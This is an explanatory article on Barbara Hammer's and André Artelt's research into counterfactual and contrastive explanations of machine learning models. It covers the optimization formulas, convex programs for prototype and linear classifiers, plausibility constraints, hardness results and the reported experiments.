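# Barbara Hammer on counterfactual and contrastive explanations of machine learning models

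## What a counterfactual explanation is, and Hammer's part in the research

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a machine learning model to make another decision. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, give the example of a bank that rejects a loan application. The applicant wants to know why, and one possible answer is that the bank would have accepted her if she had earned 500 dollars more a month and had not had a second credit card. This answer describes a slightly different applicant whom the model would have accepted, without explaining the model's inner workings. The changed version of the input is the counterfactual.

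Barbara Hammer leads the Machine Learning Group at Bielefeld University in Germany. Since 2019 she and her co-authors, especially André Artelt, have studied how to compute such explanations, how to make them realistic and how stable they are. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already proposed explaining automated decisions this way in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They used a similar example, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan at £45,000. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time, without the lender having to disclose its model. The last aim is now called recourse, meaning what a person can do to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one.

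Research on how people explain things to each other also favours this format. In his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller reports that most authors in the area take every why-question to be contrastive. Someone who asks "why P?" means "why P rather than Q?", and often leaves Q, the foil, unspoken. According to *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), the listener may then have a different foil in mind from the one the explanation addresses. A contrastive explanation states why the model gave one output and not another, and counterfactuals are the main kind. They make the foil explicit, because the other outcome has to be specified before a counterfactual can be computed.

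Artelt and Hammer also appeal to a "right to an explanation" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Legal scholars dispute this reading of the law, and Wachter and colleagues reject it outright. The EU AI Act now contains such a right. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 86 has entitled people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of seriously adverse decisions based on listed high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. But under an amending regulation, the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how far the right reaches before then.

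### The formula

Let $f$ be a trained model, $x$ the input and $y'$ the output that the person would have liked. Wachter and colleagues find the counterfactual $x'$ by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the model gives the desired output. The term $d(x,x')$ measures how far the counterfactual lies from the input, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss counts relative to that distance. In practice they solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$ and solve again, until the output is close enough to $y'$. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the optimizer adjusts the input.

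The Bielefeld papers use a variant with the weight on the other term:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\ell\bigl(h(x'),y'\bigr) + C\cdot\theta(x',x).$$

Here $h$ is the model, $\ell$ a loss function, $\theta$ a penalty for moving away from the input, and $C>0$ the weight. A large $C$ has the same effect as a small $\lambda$. Kaden, Paaßen and colleagues (2026) instead drop the weight and make the changed prediction a hard condition in *Reliable Counterfactuals for Machine Learning Models*, an overview that Hammer co-authored. They minimize the distance over all points to which the model gives a different class from that of $x$. The result is the closest counterfactual, which changes the input least under the chosen distance but need not be realistic.

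The counterfactual depends heavily on that distance. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on data about law students, using a small neural network that predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would bring each student to the average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under the plain squared Euclidean distance, the counterfactual changed little except race, which it set to −1, although the data code race only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the student needed a grade average of 8.4. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even this absurd jump counted as a small change. When they divided each squared difference by the standard deviation of its feature, the student needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1,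 which a real student could have.

Their own recommendation is a weighted Manhattan distance,

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of spread that a few outliers hardly affect. This distance tends to leave most features as they were, and that keeps the explanation short. Artelt and Hammer list it among the common choices but point out a cost: the deviations come from the training data, so someone who can only query the model cannot compute them.

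In the law-school data, the counterfactuals for Black students that had a valid race value changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depended. The same input usually has more than one counterfactual. Artelt and Hammer call this the Rashomon effect and consider it a problem because it is unclear which one to show. Wachter and colleagues would show several, in case the closest one requires a change that the person cannot make.

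### Related kinds of explanation

A feature-importance score is a number that expresses a feature's weight in the prediction. The loan applicant might learn from these scores that income mattered most, but not how much more income she would have needed. Artelt and Hammer distinguish feature-importance methods, which explain a model in terms of features, from example-based methods, including counterfactuals, which explain it using data points.

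A pertinent positive is a smallest set of an input's features that is enough for the model to keep its prediction when all other features are set to zero or another default value. For the rejected applicant, that might be the low income alone. The pertinent positive's counterpart in the literature is the pertinent negative, which is the counterfactual. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) gives "pertinent positive" as another name for a counterfactual in one sentence, but this is a misprint, and the same section goes on to use the terms correctly.

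Semifactuals are "even if" explanations, which describe changes to the input that leave the decision the same, such as "Even if you had earned 200 dollars more, the bank would have rejected you." Kaden and colleagues consider them useful for showing that a result was bound to happen despite small changes, and for explaining why a model abstains from making a prediction.

Adversarial examples are harder to separate from counterfactuals. They are inputs that somebody has altered slightly in order to make a model err. Kaden and colleagues compare the two as follows:

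| | Adversarial example | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The model's class for the new point differs from the *true* class of the original | The model's class for the new point differs from *the model's* class for the original |
| Size of the change | Below a fixed threshold | As small as possible |
| Goal | Fool the model | Explore and explain the model's limits |
| Distance | May be one under which people hardly notice the change | Should be consistent with the model |

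This comparison does not always distinguish the two. If the model classified the original correctly and a tiny change flips its prediction, the new point meets both conditions, and only the purpose and the choice of distance differ. Wachter and colleagues had already written that one well-known attack computes "a counterfactual by a different name". Artelt and Hammer met this difficulty in their first experiments. They compressed two of their three data sets to a few dimensions beforehand, partly because a small perturbation of the original data was enough to change the class.

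An applicant gains nothing from such a counterfactual. Much of the later work therefore concerns plausible counterfactuals, which must also lie where real data from the target class are common.

### Why Hammer's group began with prototypes

In 2019 most methods for computing counterfactuals treated the model as a black box. These methods worked for any model but were slow. Artelt and Hammer instead used the structure of one family of models, learning vector quantization (LVQ).

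An LVQ classifier stores a few labelled typical points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the nearest one. With prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and labels $o_1,\dots,o_n$,

$$h(x)=o_i,\qquad i=\arg\min_j\, d(x,p_j),\qquad d(x,p)=(x-p)^{\top}\Omega\,(x-p).$$

In the basic version, $\Omega$ is the identity matrix, so $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance. Other versions learn $\Omega$ from the data, so that some features or combinations of features count more. Some learn a separate matrix for each class or prototype.

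Suppose a bank's model used only monthly income, with a "reject" prototype at 2,000 dollars and an "accept" prototype at 3,400. The boundary lies halfway, at 2,700. An applicant who earns 2,200 is nearer to "reject", and her closest counterfactual is an income just over 500 dollars higher. With more features and prototypes, a counterfactual still has to lie closer to some prototype of the desired class than to every prototype of any other class. A solution always exists, because a prototype of the desired class is itself one. For the simpler LVQ versions, the search becomes a convex program, an optimization problem in which every local optimum is a global one. Standard software quickly solves the kinds that arise here.

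Hammer knew prototype-based models well. Kaden and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Fischer, Hammer and Wersing on when a prototype classifier should not classify an input, and a 2016 overview of prototype-based models by Biehl, Hammer and Villmann. Starting with these models had a drawback, because a method that relies on prototypes offers little guidance on how to explain a deep network.

### The people and the papers

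Artelt took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Bielefeld and joined Hammer's group in 2019, according to Bielefeld University. He is first author of most of the papers on counterfactuals. In his first year he released CEML, a Python toolbox for computing counterfactuals, and wrote the LVQ paper and a survey of computational methods with Hammer. In 2020 the two proposed density constraints, which keep a counterfactual close to real data.

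From 2021, more researchers joined the work. Fabian Hinder and Valerie Vaquet, who also work on data that change over time, wrote two papers with Artelt, Hammer and others. One examined the instability of counterfactuals, defined as the expected distance between the counterfactual of an input and that of a slightly perturbed copy. The other used counterfactuals to explain model adaptation, which means updating a trained model to fit new data while keeping it close to the old one. In 2022 Hinder was first author of a paper that applied contrastive explanations to concept drift, a change over time in the distribution of the data. Ulrike Kuhl, with Artelt and Hammer, published experiments in 2022 and 2023 on what people learn from counterfactuals. Artelt and Hammer also worked on semifactuals in 2022, for classifiers that can abstain from a decision.

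Artelt completed his doctoral thesis, on contrasting explanations, in 2024, according to Bielefeld University's publication record. In the same year he, Sharma, Lecué and Hammer studied how manipulated training data affect counterfactuals. He has also written on the subject without Hammer. His *Publications* page lists papers with Gregoriades alone, on employees who leave and customers who might buy again. The most recent work covered here is an overview by Kaden, Benjamin Paaßen, Ronny Schubert, Hammer and Thomas Villmann, which opened a special session on counterfactuals at ESANN, a European symposium on neural networks, in April 2026.

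Hammer's interest in explanation extends to feature scores. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Colloquium with Prof. Barbara Hammer on Explainable AI* (2025) announced a talk for 11 December 2025 focusing on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features as cooperative game theory divides a payoff among players. A feature's score is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. The talk's theme was interaction between features, which individual scores can hide. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when an applicant has both a high income and a clean credit record, and 0 otherwise, each feature scores one half for an applicant with both. A model that adds half a point for each feature produces the same scores, though in the first model neither feature has any effect alone. The announcement lists uniqueness and plausibility among the central challenges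 for explanations in general, and Artelt and Hammer had raised both as difficulties for counterfactuals in 2019. Kaden and colleagues point to methods that combine the two approaches, using Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, to limit how many features a counterfactual changes.

### Five requirements

Kaden and colleagues say a reliable counterfactual needs validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and actionability. They call a counterfactual valid if it is the original input plus a change, preferably one generated by a mathematically well-defined function. Elsewhere, validity usually means that the model's prediction changes. Proximity means that the counterfactual is close to the input, and sparsity means that the change is simple, for example because it alters as few features as possible. A plausible counterfactual is realistic, which rules out the law student with a grade average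 of 8.4. Actionability means that the person can make the change, which rules out making an applicant ten years younger, even though the younger applicant may be realistic.

These demands compete. The nearest point across a decision boundary may lie where no real data exist, and Kaden and colleagues warn that current systems can set people unachievable goals. Even if a goal is realistic, there may be no feasible way to reach it from the person's current situation. Kaden and colleagues judge that research has made substantial progress but remains far from sufficient in the field, mainly because the right method depends on the application and usually requires expert knowledge of it, including to choose a distance measure that reflects which changes are feasible.

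## Computing counterfactuals for prototype, linear and other classifiers

In the weighted formula, the counterfactual depends on the choice of $C$. In their paper on LVQ, Artelt and Hammer avoid that choice by making the desired prediction a hard condition, as Kaden and colleagues later did:

$$\min_{x'}\;\theta(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x')=y'.$$

Every solution now has the right prediction, but the condition can make the problem hard to solve because the region that a model assigns to a class can have a complicated shape. The problem becomes easy if that region can be split into a manageable number of convex pieces. A piece is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

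For the simpler LVQ models it does, with one piece for each prototype of the target class. Artelt and Hammer therefore solve one problem for each such prototype $p_i$,

$$\min_{x'}\;\theta(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',p_i)+\epsilon\le d(x',p_j)\ \text{ for every } p_j \text{ of another class},$$

and keep the answer that changes the input least. The small number $\epsilon>0$ keeps the counterfactual off the decision boundary. The target class's other prototypes do not appear in the condition, since a point nearer to one of them would get the same label anyway. The problems are independent of each other, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

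### One shared metric

Suppose all prototypes share the matrix $\Omega$. Written out, $d(x',p_i)<d(x',p_j)$ becomes

$$x'^{\top}\Omega x'-2x'^{\top}\Omega p_i+p_i^{\top}\Omega p_i\;<\;x'^{\top}\Omega x'-2x'^{\top}\Omega p_j+p_j^{\top}\Omega p_j.$$

The quadratic term $x'^{\top}\Omega x'$ stands on both sides and cancels. Dividing the rest by two leaves

$$x'^{\top}\Omega(p_j-p_i)+\tfrac12\bigl(p_i^{\top}\Omega p_i-p_j^{\top}\Omega p_j\bigr)<0,$$

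which is linear in $x'$. Each competing prototype cuts off a half-space, and what remains is a convex region with flat sides.

The choice of $\theta$ determines the type of convex program. The squared Euclidean distance gives a quadratic program. The weighted Manhattan distance, with weight $\alpha_k$ for feature $k$, gives a linear program once auxiliary variables replace its absolute values. This program minimizes the sum of the variables $\beta_k$, one per feature, subject to $\beta_k\ge\alpha_k(x'_k-x_k)$ and $\beta_k\ge\alpha_k(x_k-x'_k)$.

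Suppose a model has a "reject" prototype at $(0,0)$ and "accept" prototypes at $(4,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and an applicant is at $(1,1)$. Her squared distances to the three are 2, 10 and 5, so the model rejects her. To be as near to $(4,0)$ as to $(0,0)$, she needs a first coordinate of at least 2, and the closest such point is $(2,1)$, at a distance of 1. To be as near to $(0,3)$ as to $(0,0)$, she needs a second coordinate of at least 1.5, and the closest such point is $(1,\,1.5)$, at a distance of 0.5. The counterfactual is therefore a point just beyond $(1,\,1.5)$, which itself lies on the boundary.

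Trying only the nearest accept prototype can miss the closest counterfactual. Suppose there is another accept prototype at $(2.6,\,2.6)$, slightly farther from the applicant than $(0,3)$. Its condition is that the two coordinates sum to at least 2.6, and $(1.3,\,1.3)$ meets it at a Euclidean distance of 0.42 from the applicant. Under the Manhattan distance, the same change has length 0.6, and $(1,\,1.5)$ remains the best answer.

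With the original three prototypes, the weighted sum is less predictable. Suppose the loss is the squared distance to the nearest accept prototype and the penalty is the Manhattan distance from the applicant. With $C=1$ the minimum lies at $(0.5,\,2.5)$, four times as far from the applicant as necessary. With $C=5$ it lies at $(1,1)$, where the model still rejects her.

Domain knowledge is easy to add to the constrained version. Artelt and Hammer can hold a feature constant if the person cannot change it, or limit its range, and the program stays linear or quadratic.

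### A separate metric for each prototype

The quadratic terms cancel only because both distances use the same matrix. If each class or prototype has its own matrix, the condition keeps the term $\tfrac12 x'^{\top}(\Omega_i-\Omega_j)x'$. This term can curve upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so the permitted region may not be convex. Problems of this general form are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all of them would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

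Artelt and Hammer settle for an approximation. They write the condition as $f(x')-g(x')\le 0$, where $f$ and $g$ are both convex. Starting from the target prototype, they replace $g$ by its tangent at the current point, solve the resulting convex problem, move to the solution and repeat. A tangent never lies above a convex function, so any point that meets the substitute condition also meets the original one. But the procedure can stop at a counterfactual that is not the closest.

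### The comparison with black-box search

The 2019 experiment used models with three prototypes per class on data about breast tumours, handwritten digits and house prices. Artelt and Hammer compared their programs with two general search methods. Downhill-Simplex moves a small cluster of trial points towards better values, while CMA-ES draws random candidates from a distribution that it keeps adapting. Both search methods minimized a weighted sum in which the loss was the distance to the nearest prototype of the target class. The table gives the mean Manhattan distance between input and counterfactual. GLVQ uses the Euclidean distance, GMLVQ one learned metric and LGMLVQ several local ones.

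| Data | Model | Downhill-Simplex | CMA-ES | Artelt and Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | GLVQ | 3.26 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| | GMLVQ | 2.71 | 6.49 | 2.46 |
| | LGMLVQ | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Digits | GLVQ | 6.51 | 6.53 | 3.99 |
| | GMLVQ | 21.34 | 11.63 | 4.40 |
| | LGMLVQ | 8.12 | 7.88 | 7.53 |
| House prices | GLVQ | 3.81 | 3.85 | 3.32 |
| | GMLVQ | 5.06 | 8.63 | 3.78 |
| | LGMLVQ | 12.74 | 12.59 | 8.20 |

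The new method found closer counterfactuals in all nine rows and was 1.5 to 158 times faster. On the models with local metrics, the black-box searches found no counterfactual in 5 to 60 per cent of cases.

Part of the difference in distance probably comes from the formulation rather than the search. As the example with $C=1$ shows, such a weighted sum can have its minimum well beyond the boundary, and then even a perfect search returns a distant point. The experiment does not show how Downhill-Simplex or CMA-ES would have done on the constrained problem. It was also small, with the digits compressed to ten dimensions and the tumour data to five.

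### Linear models, Gaussian classifiers and trees

The same approach works for other models whose decision regions have a simple form. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, reviewed the known methods and added programs for models that nobody had treated before, but ran no experiments on them.

The easiest case is a classifier that separates two classes by a flat boundary, $h(x)=\operatorname{sign}(w^{\top}x+b)$. Logistic regression, linear support vector machines and the perceptron all have this form. With the classes coded as $-1$ and $1$, requiring the prediction $y'$ gives one linear condition, $y'(w^{\top}x'+b)>0$. Under the Euclidean cost, the counterfactual is found by moving perpendicular to the boundary until just past it. Under the Manhattan cost, the cost is lowest when only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost changes.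 The explanation is then short, but that feature may need an extreme value. Softmax regression handles several classes and needs one linear condition for each competing class. Linear regression outputs a number, and two linear conditions keep it within a tolerance of the requested value.

Quadratic discriminant analysis fits a normal distribution to each class, with a separate covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$. Comparing two classes leaves the quadratic term $\tfrac12x'^{\top}(\Sigma_i^{-1}-\Sigma_j^{-1})x'$, so the problem has the same structure as LVQ with local metrics, and the same approximation applies. With only two classes, however, there is a single quadratic condition. Under the Euclidean distance, a semidefinite program then finds the exact optimum, and such programs are also convex and efficiently solvable. The same holds for local LVQ with two classes and one prototype per class.

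A decision tree needs no such program. Artelt and Hammer list the leaves that have the desired prediction, compute the smallest change that would bring the input to each leaf, and choose the smallest of these changes. This method fails for a forest of trees because a change that flips one tree's prediction may also alter the votes of others, and the problem is NP-hard. One heuristic starts from the counterfactual of a single tree and searches for a nearby input on which fewer trees disagree with the desired prediction. Another tests whether any single tree's counterfactual flips the prediction of the whole forest, but it may not find a counterfactual.

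The survey covers model-specific methods only for untransformed inputs, since a non-linear transformation usually destroys convexity. That leaves gradient-based or black-box search for deep networks. In 2019, Artelt's toolbox CEML contained these general searches and the tree methods. Artelt and Hammer published the code for the other models separately and planned to add it to CEML.

### Pertinent positives

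In *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) compute pertinent positives in two phases. The first phase minimizes the sum of absolute feature values while keeping the point in its original class under the model. The second phase keeps the features that reached zero switched off and moves the others as close as possible to their original values. For linear classifiers and for LVQ with a shared metric, both phases are linear programs.

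If the remaining features must keep their original values, no mathematical program has to be solved for a linear classifier. Each feature contributes $z_i=y\,w_ix_i$ to the decision, where $y$ is the predicted class. One sorts the contributions and adds them from the largest down until the total, including the offset $yb$, exceeds zero. With contributions of 3, 2 and 0.5 and an offset of −4, the first two features are enough.

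Artelt and Hammer tested the two-phase method on four standard data sets. With logistic regression, it switched off all features but one every time, matching the exact method. On the tumour data, for example, it switched off 29 of 30 features, compared with about 17 with quadratic discriminant analysis. The second phase usually brought the remaining values much closer to the originals. With logistic regression on the Iris flower measurements, the mean deviation fell from 0.62 to 0.01. On the tumour data, the second phase did not help logistic regression or LVQ.

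The first phase's objective and condition involve the original class but not the original feature values, so its exact solution can be the same for every input in a class. For a linear classifier, it keeps the feature with the largest weight, whether or not that feature contributed to the person's classification. Limiting each feature to values between zero and its original value would fix this problem, and the formulation allows such limits.

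The pertinent positives and counterfactuals also often involved the same features, which undercuts a claim about their usefulness. Artelt and Hammer argue that the two are most informative when they involve different features, and they describe the measured overlap as small. But for logistic regression and quadratic discriminant analysis, the mean overlap equals the mean number of features left on in all four data sets, so the counterfactual changed every feature that the pertinent positive kept. This is unsurprising for logistic regression, because both linear programs pick out the feature with the largest weight. Only LVQ gave clearly different features, and only on two of the data sets.

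### Explaining why a model declines to classify

Some classifiers return no label when they are too uncertain. An applicant or a patient may then want to know what would have made a decision possible. In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) replace the condition on the class with a condition on certainty. They minimize the Manhattan distance subject to $r(x')\ge\theta$, where $r$ measures certainty and $\theta$ is now the threshold below which the classifier returns no label.

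One such measure compares the distance $d_+$ to the nearest prototype with the distance $d_-$ to the nearest prototype of another class:

$$r(x)=\frac{d_--d_+}{d_-+d_+}.$$

The condition $r(x')\ge\theta$ rearranges to $(1+\theta)d_+-(1-\theta)d_-\le 0$. The quadratic terms no longer cancel, but they leave $2\theta\,x'^{\top}\Omega x'$, which is convex for a positive threshold, so there is again one convex program per prototype. A measure based on the distance to the decision boundary gives linear programs. A third measure, based on estimated class probabilities, has no such structure, so the researchers offer either a general solver or a convex approximation that requires many more programs.

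They tested all three on wine samples and on medical data about breast tumours, liver fibrosis and chromosomal abnormalities in pregnancy. With the boundary measure, their counterfactuals changed about two to four features on average, while those from a black-box search changed 10 to 28. With the probability measure, the advantage was much smaller, and it disappeared on the pregnancy data. There the new method changed 12.55 features, while taking the closest training example that the model did not decline changed 11.

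However, short explanations can miss the cause. In another test, the researchers added noise to 30 per cent of the features, selected the inputs that the model declined as a result, and counted how many of the noisy features the counterfactual included. With the boundary measure, the new method recovered only 45 to 72 per cent. The black-box search recovered all of them, but it changes nearly every feature, so this result means little. On the tumour data, the noise affected about nine features, and a counterfactual that changes four cannot include them all. Artelt and colleagues accept that sparsity alone does not always give the best explanation.

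### Where efficient computation ends

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026), which Artelt wrote without Hammer, collects the known results on computing closest counterfactuals. For a single perceptron, a decision tree or a monotonic classifier (one whose output never falls when a feature rises), there is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks with ReLU activation, and it is also NP-hard for forests and even for an ensemble of perceptrons. Most of these results assume binary features.

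Requiring a counterfactual to be plausible can make an easy problem hard. Artelt and colleagues report a result by Amir, Bassan and Katz in which a second model is used to check whether a counterfactual is realistic. If that second model may be any ReLU network, the problem becomes NP-complete even for a single perceptron. This is a worst-case result, and simpler plausibility tests can take much less computation.

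The new theorems show that the weighted objective is hard to approximate for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with binary inputs and a numerical output. Unless P = NP, which most researchers believe is false, the following holds for any polynomial $p$: no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the best one, where $n$ is the size of the model.

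The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Artelt and colleagues build a model that outputs 0 if its input satisfies the formula and a huge number otherwise, then request the output 0. Any answer within the permitted factor must produce exactly 0, so it satisfies the formula.

The overview lists nearest neighbours among the hard cases, although a nearest-neighbour classifier that consults one neighbour is an LVQ model in which every training point is a prototype. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) resolves this apparent conflict with the LVQ result by showing that the difficulty depends on the distance, when the same distance is used to classify points and to measure the change. Finding the closest counterfactual takes polynomial time with the Euclidean distance for any fixed number of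 neighbours, but is NP-complete with the Manhattan distance or with binary features.

Artelt and Hammer used the Manhattan distance only to measure how far the counterfactual is from the original input. Their classifier still compared squared Euclidean distances, so the quadratic terms cancelled and the conditions stayed linear. If the classifier itself uses the Manhattan distance, the absolute values do not cancel and the region defined by the conditions need not be convex. Their efficient programs also rely on continuous features. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether the applicant has a second credit card, turns a linear program into an integer program.

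Problems that are NP-hard in the worst case can still be solved quickly in practice. Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for one-neighbour classifiers with hundreds of features and thousands of data points in under two minutes, even for the hard versions of the problem. In one image of a handwritten 4, changing 13 of the 784 pixels made the classifier label it a 9.

Artelt and colleagues conclude that it might be reasonable to stop looking for the closest counterfactual and accept one with useful properties. This is sensible advice for applicants, who may not care whether a target is the nearest possible, but the theorems still apply. In the models built for the proof, finding any input with the requested output, however distant, amounts to solving the formula. In practice, though, a bank normally has past applicants whom its model accepted, and any of them can serve as a first counterfactual.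 The paper's call to study average cases instead of worst ones therefore seems the more promising suggestion.

### The definition in current research

Formal work still usually studies the closest counterfactual. Barceló and colleagues cite the 2019 LVQ paper for the idea, and the hardness results of 2026 start from the constrained problem. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, analyse the same kind of explanation for features with finitely many values, though they do not cite the Bielefeld group. They set out nine properties that one might want from a method and prove which combinations are possible. This gives five types of counterfactual, and all methods that minimize a distance fall under just one of them.

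This type proposes changes that work for the person concerned but may not work for others. For example, the model may accept one applicant with an income of 35,000 dollars and reject another with the same income. Another type, the necessary reason, identifies the part of the input that caused the decision, meaning that any other value there would change the decision. Amgoud and Cooper think people would prefer necessary reasons because they are shorter, but they ran no user study. They also prove that a closest counterfactual always exists, while a necessary reason may not.

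A user can also ask a language model to write a counterfactual for its own decision, without any optimization. This does not guarantee that the change is small or that the model would decide differently. The only way to find out whether the decision changes is to run the model on the changed input.

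## Making counterfactuals plausible, and whether that helps users

One house in the 2019 LVQ experiments had 1,120 square feet on the first floor and 468 on the second, for a living area of 1,588. The model classed it as expensive, meaning at least 160,000 dollars. Artelt and Hammer computed a counterfactual house that the model classed as cheap, with 366 square feet on the first floor, 1,824 on the second and a living area of 2,225. The cheap house was therefore 40 per cent larger than the expensive one, and its second floor was five times the size of its first.

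They then added a constraint by hand that the second floor must not be larger than the first. The new counterfactual had two floors of 1,454 square feet each and a living area of 3,125. It is no longer top-heavy, but it is almost twice the size of the original and still counts as cheap. The floor areas also don't add up. In the original house the two floors sum to the living area, but they fall 35 square feet short of it in the first counterfactual and 217 short in the constrained one. Somebody has to think of each further constraint, although one linear constraint could enforce the sum and another could stop the living area from growing.

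### A minimum density

The alternative is to derive the constraint from data. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, add one condition to the constrained problem:

$$\min_{x'}\;\theta(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x')=y',\quad \hat p_{y'}(x')\ge\delta.$$

Here $\hat p_{y'}$ estimates how densely the training examples of the target class lie around a point, and $\delta$ is the lowest density that counts as plausible. In the earlier example, the bank's model uses only monthly income and accepts applicants above 2,700 dollars. Suppose the incomes in the "accept" class form a bell curve around 3,400 dollars, with half of them between 3,200 and 3,600. If $\delta$ is the density at the edges of that range, the applicant who earns 2,200 gets a plausible counterfactual of 3,200, compared with just over 2,700 for her closest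 counterfactual.

The difficulty is to keep the problem convex. A kernel density estimator, which places a small bump on every training example and adds the bumps up, can have many separate peaks. A Gaussian mixture adds up only $m$ normal distributions,

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j),$$

with weights $\pi_j$, means $\mu_j$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_j$. Even so, the region where this sum exceeds a threshold need not be convex. Artelt and Hammer therefore replace the sum by its largest term, $q(x)=\max_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$. No term is negative and none exceeds the largest, so

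$$q(x)\;\le\;\hat p(x)\;\le\;m\,q(x).$$

The left-hand inequality guarantees that if $q(x')\ge\delta$, the density under the full mixture is also at least $\delta$. The right-hand one ensures that any point with a mixture density of $m\delta$ or more passes the test, so the approximation can wrongly exclude only points with a mixture density of at least $\delta$ but below $m\delta$.

The largest term reaches $\delta$ as soon as any one term does. For component $j$, taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 gives

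$$(x'-\mu_j)^{\top}\Sigma_j^{-1}(x'-\mu_j)+c_j\le-2\log\delta,$$

where $c_j$ collects the constants. This is a convex quadratic constraint, and the points that satisfy it form an ellipsoid around the component's mean. As with the prototypes in LVQ, the method solves one problem per component and keeps the nearest answer. Some of these problems may have no solution, because an ellipsoid need not reach into the region that the model assigns to the target class. For linear classifiers, decision trees and LVQ with a shared metric, every problem is convex.

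Earlier methods either restricted the choice of counterfactuals or could not guarantee that they were plausible. One of them, FACE, connects the input to a real example of the target class through a chain of neighbouring training examples. Artelt and Hammer object that this is a serious restriction where data are sparse. Another method adds a penalty based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input. The penalty discourages implausible results but does not rule them out, and it needs careful tuning. Every result must satisfy the density constraint, though its guarantee of plausibility depends on how well the mixture fits the data.

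### What the added density costs

Artelt and Hammer tested the constraint on five data sets with two classifiers, softmax regression and a decision tree. For each test example, they computed one counterfactual without the constraint and one with it, using the same randomly chosen target class and the Manhattan distance for both. They set $\delta$ to the median density of the target class's training examples, a strict threshold that about half of those real examples would fail. They measured the results with a kernel density estimator instead of the mixture used in the constraint. The table gives medians.

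| Data | Classifier | Log-density, without | Log-density, with | Distance, without | Distance, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Softmax | −34.55 | −0.75 | 1.80 | 4.06 |
| | Tree | −40.55 | −0.73 | 1.19 | 4.06 |
| Digits | Softmax | −164.03 | −112.40 | 36.74 | 110.10 |
| | Tree | −170.25 | −110.48 | 36.69 | 114.78 |
| Wine | Softmax | −82.31 | −37.58 | 5.19 | 49.59 |
| | Tree | −102.44 | −34.38 | 3.92 | 66.92 |
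| Breast tumours | Softmax | −46.52 | −27.0 | 33.26 | 81.47 |
| | Tree | −43.44 | −25.55 | 0.01 | 22.27 |
| House prices | Softmax | −39.51 | −38.12 | 5.0 | 9.54 |
| | Tree | −40.49 | −37.84 | 0.01 | 14.92 |

Density rose in all ten rows, as expected of a method that requires it. It rose only about fourfold on house prices with softmax regression, but by more than fourteen orders of magnitude on Iris. Distance also increased, roughly doubling in the mildest case and growing almost tenfold on the wine data with softmax regression. For two of the trees, the closest counterfactuals were only 0.01 away, practically the original input moved just across a threshold, so the extra distance was useful there.

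In the digit images, most counterfactuals computed without the constraint still looked like the original digit, while most computed with it looked like the requested one. Only Artelt and Hammer judged the results, and they warn that looking at some samples does not replace a user study.

The constraint does not depend on the rest of the problem, so Artelt and Hammer later reused it to make pertinent positives realistic, giving up some closeness. But the Gaussian mixture it relies on is hard to fit when there are many features. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) keeps their formulation but replaces the mixture with a normalizing flow, a model that learns an invertible transformation from a simple distribution to that of the data. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also requires high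 density and uses normalizing flows. Flows can represent more complicated data than the mixture can, but they do not yield one convex problem per component.

### Features that change together

A realistic target can still be poor advice if the person cannot change its features independently. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, therefore search for an action $a$ instead of a new point. A function turns the action into the counterfactual:

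$$x'=x+R\,a,$$

where $R$ is the correlation matrix of the features. An action on one feature now moves every feature that correlates with it. The method penalizes the size of $a$, so the side effects cost nothing. Because the function is linear in $a$, the problems stay convex.

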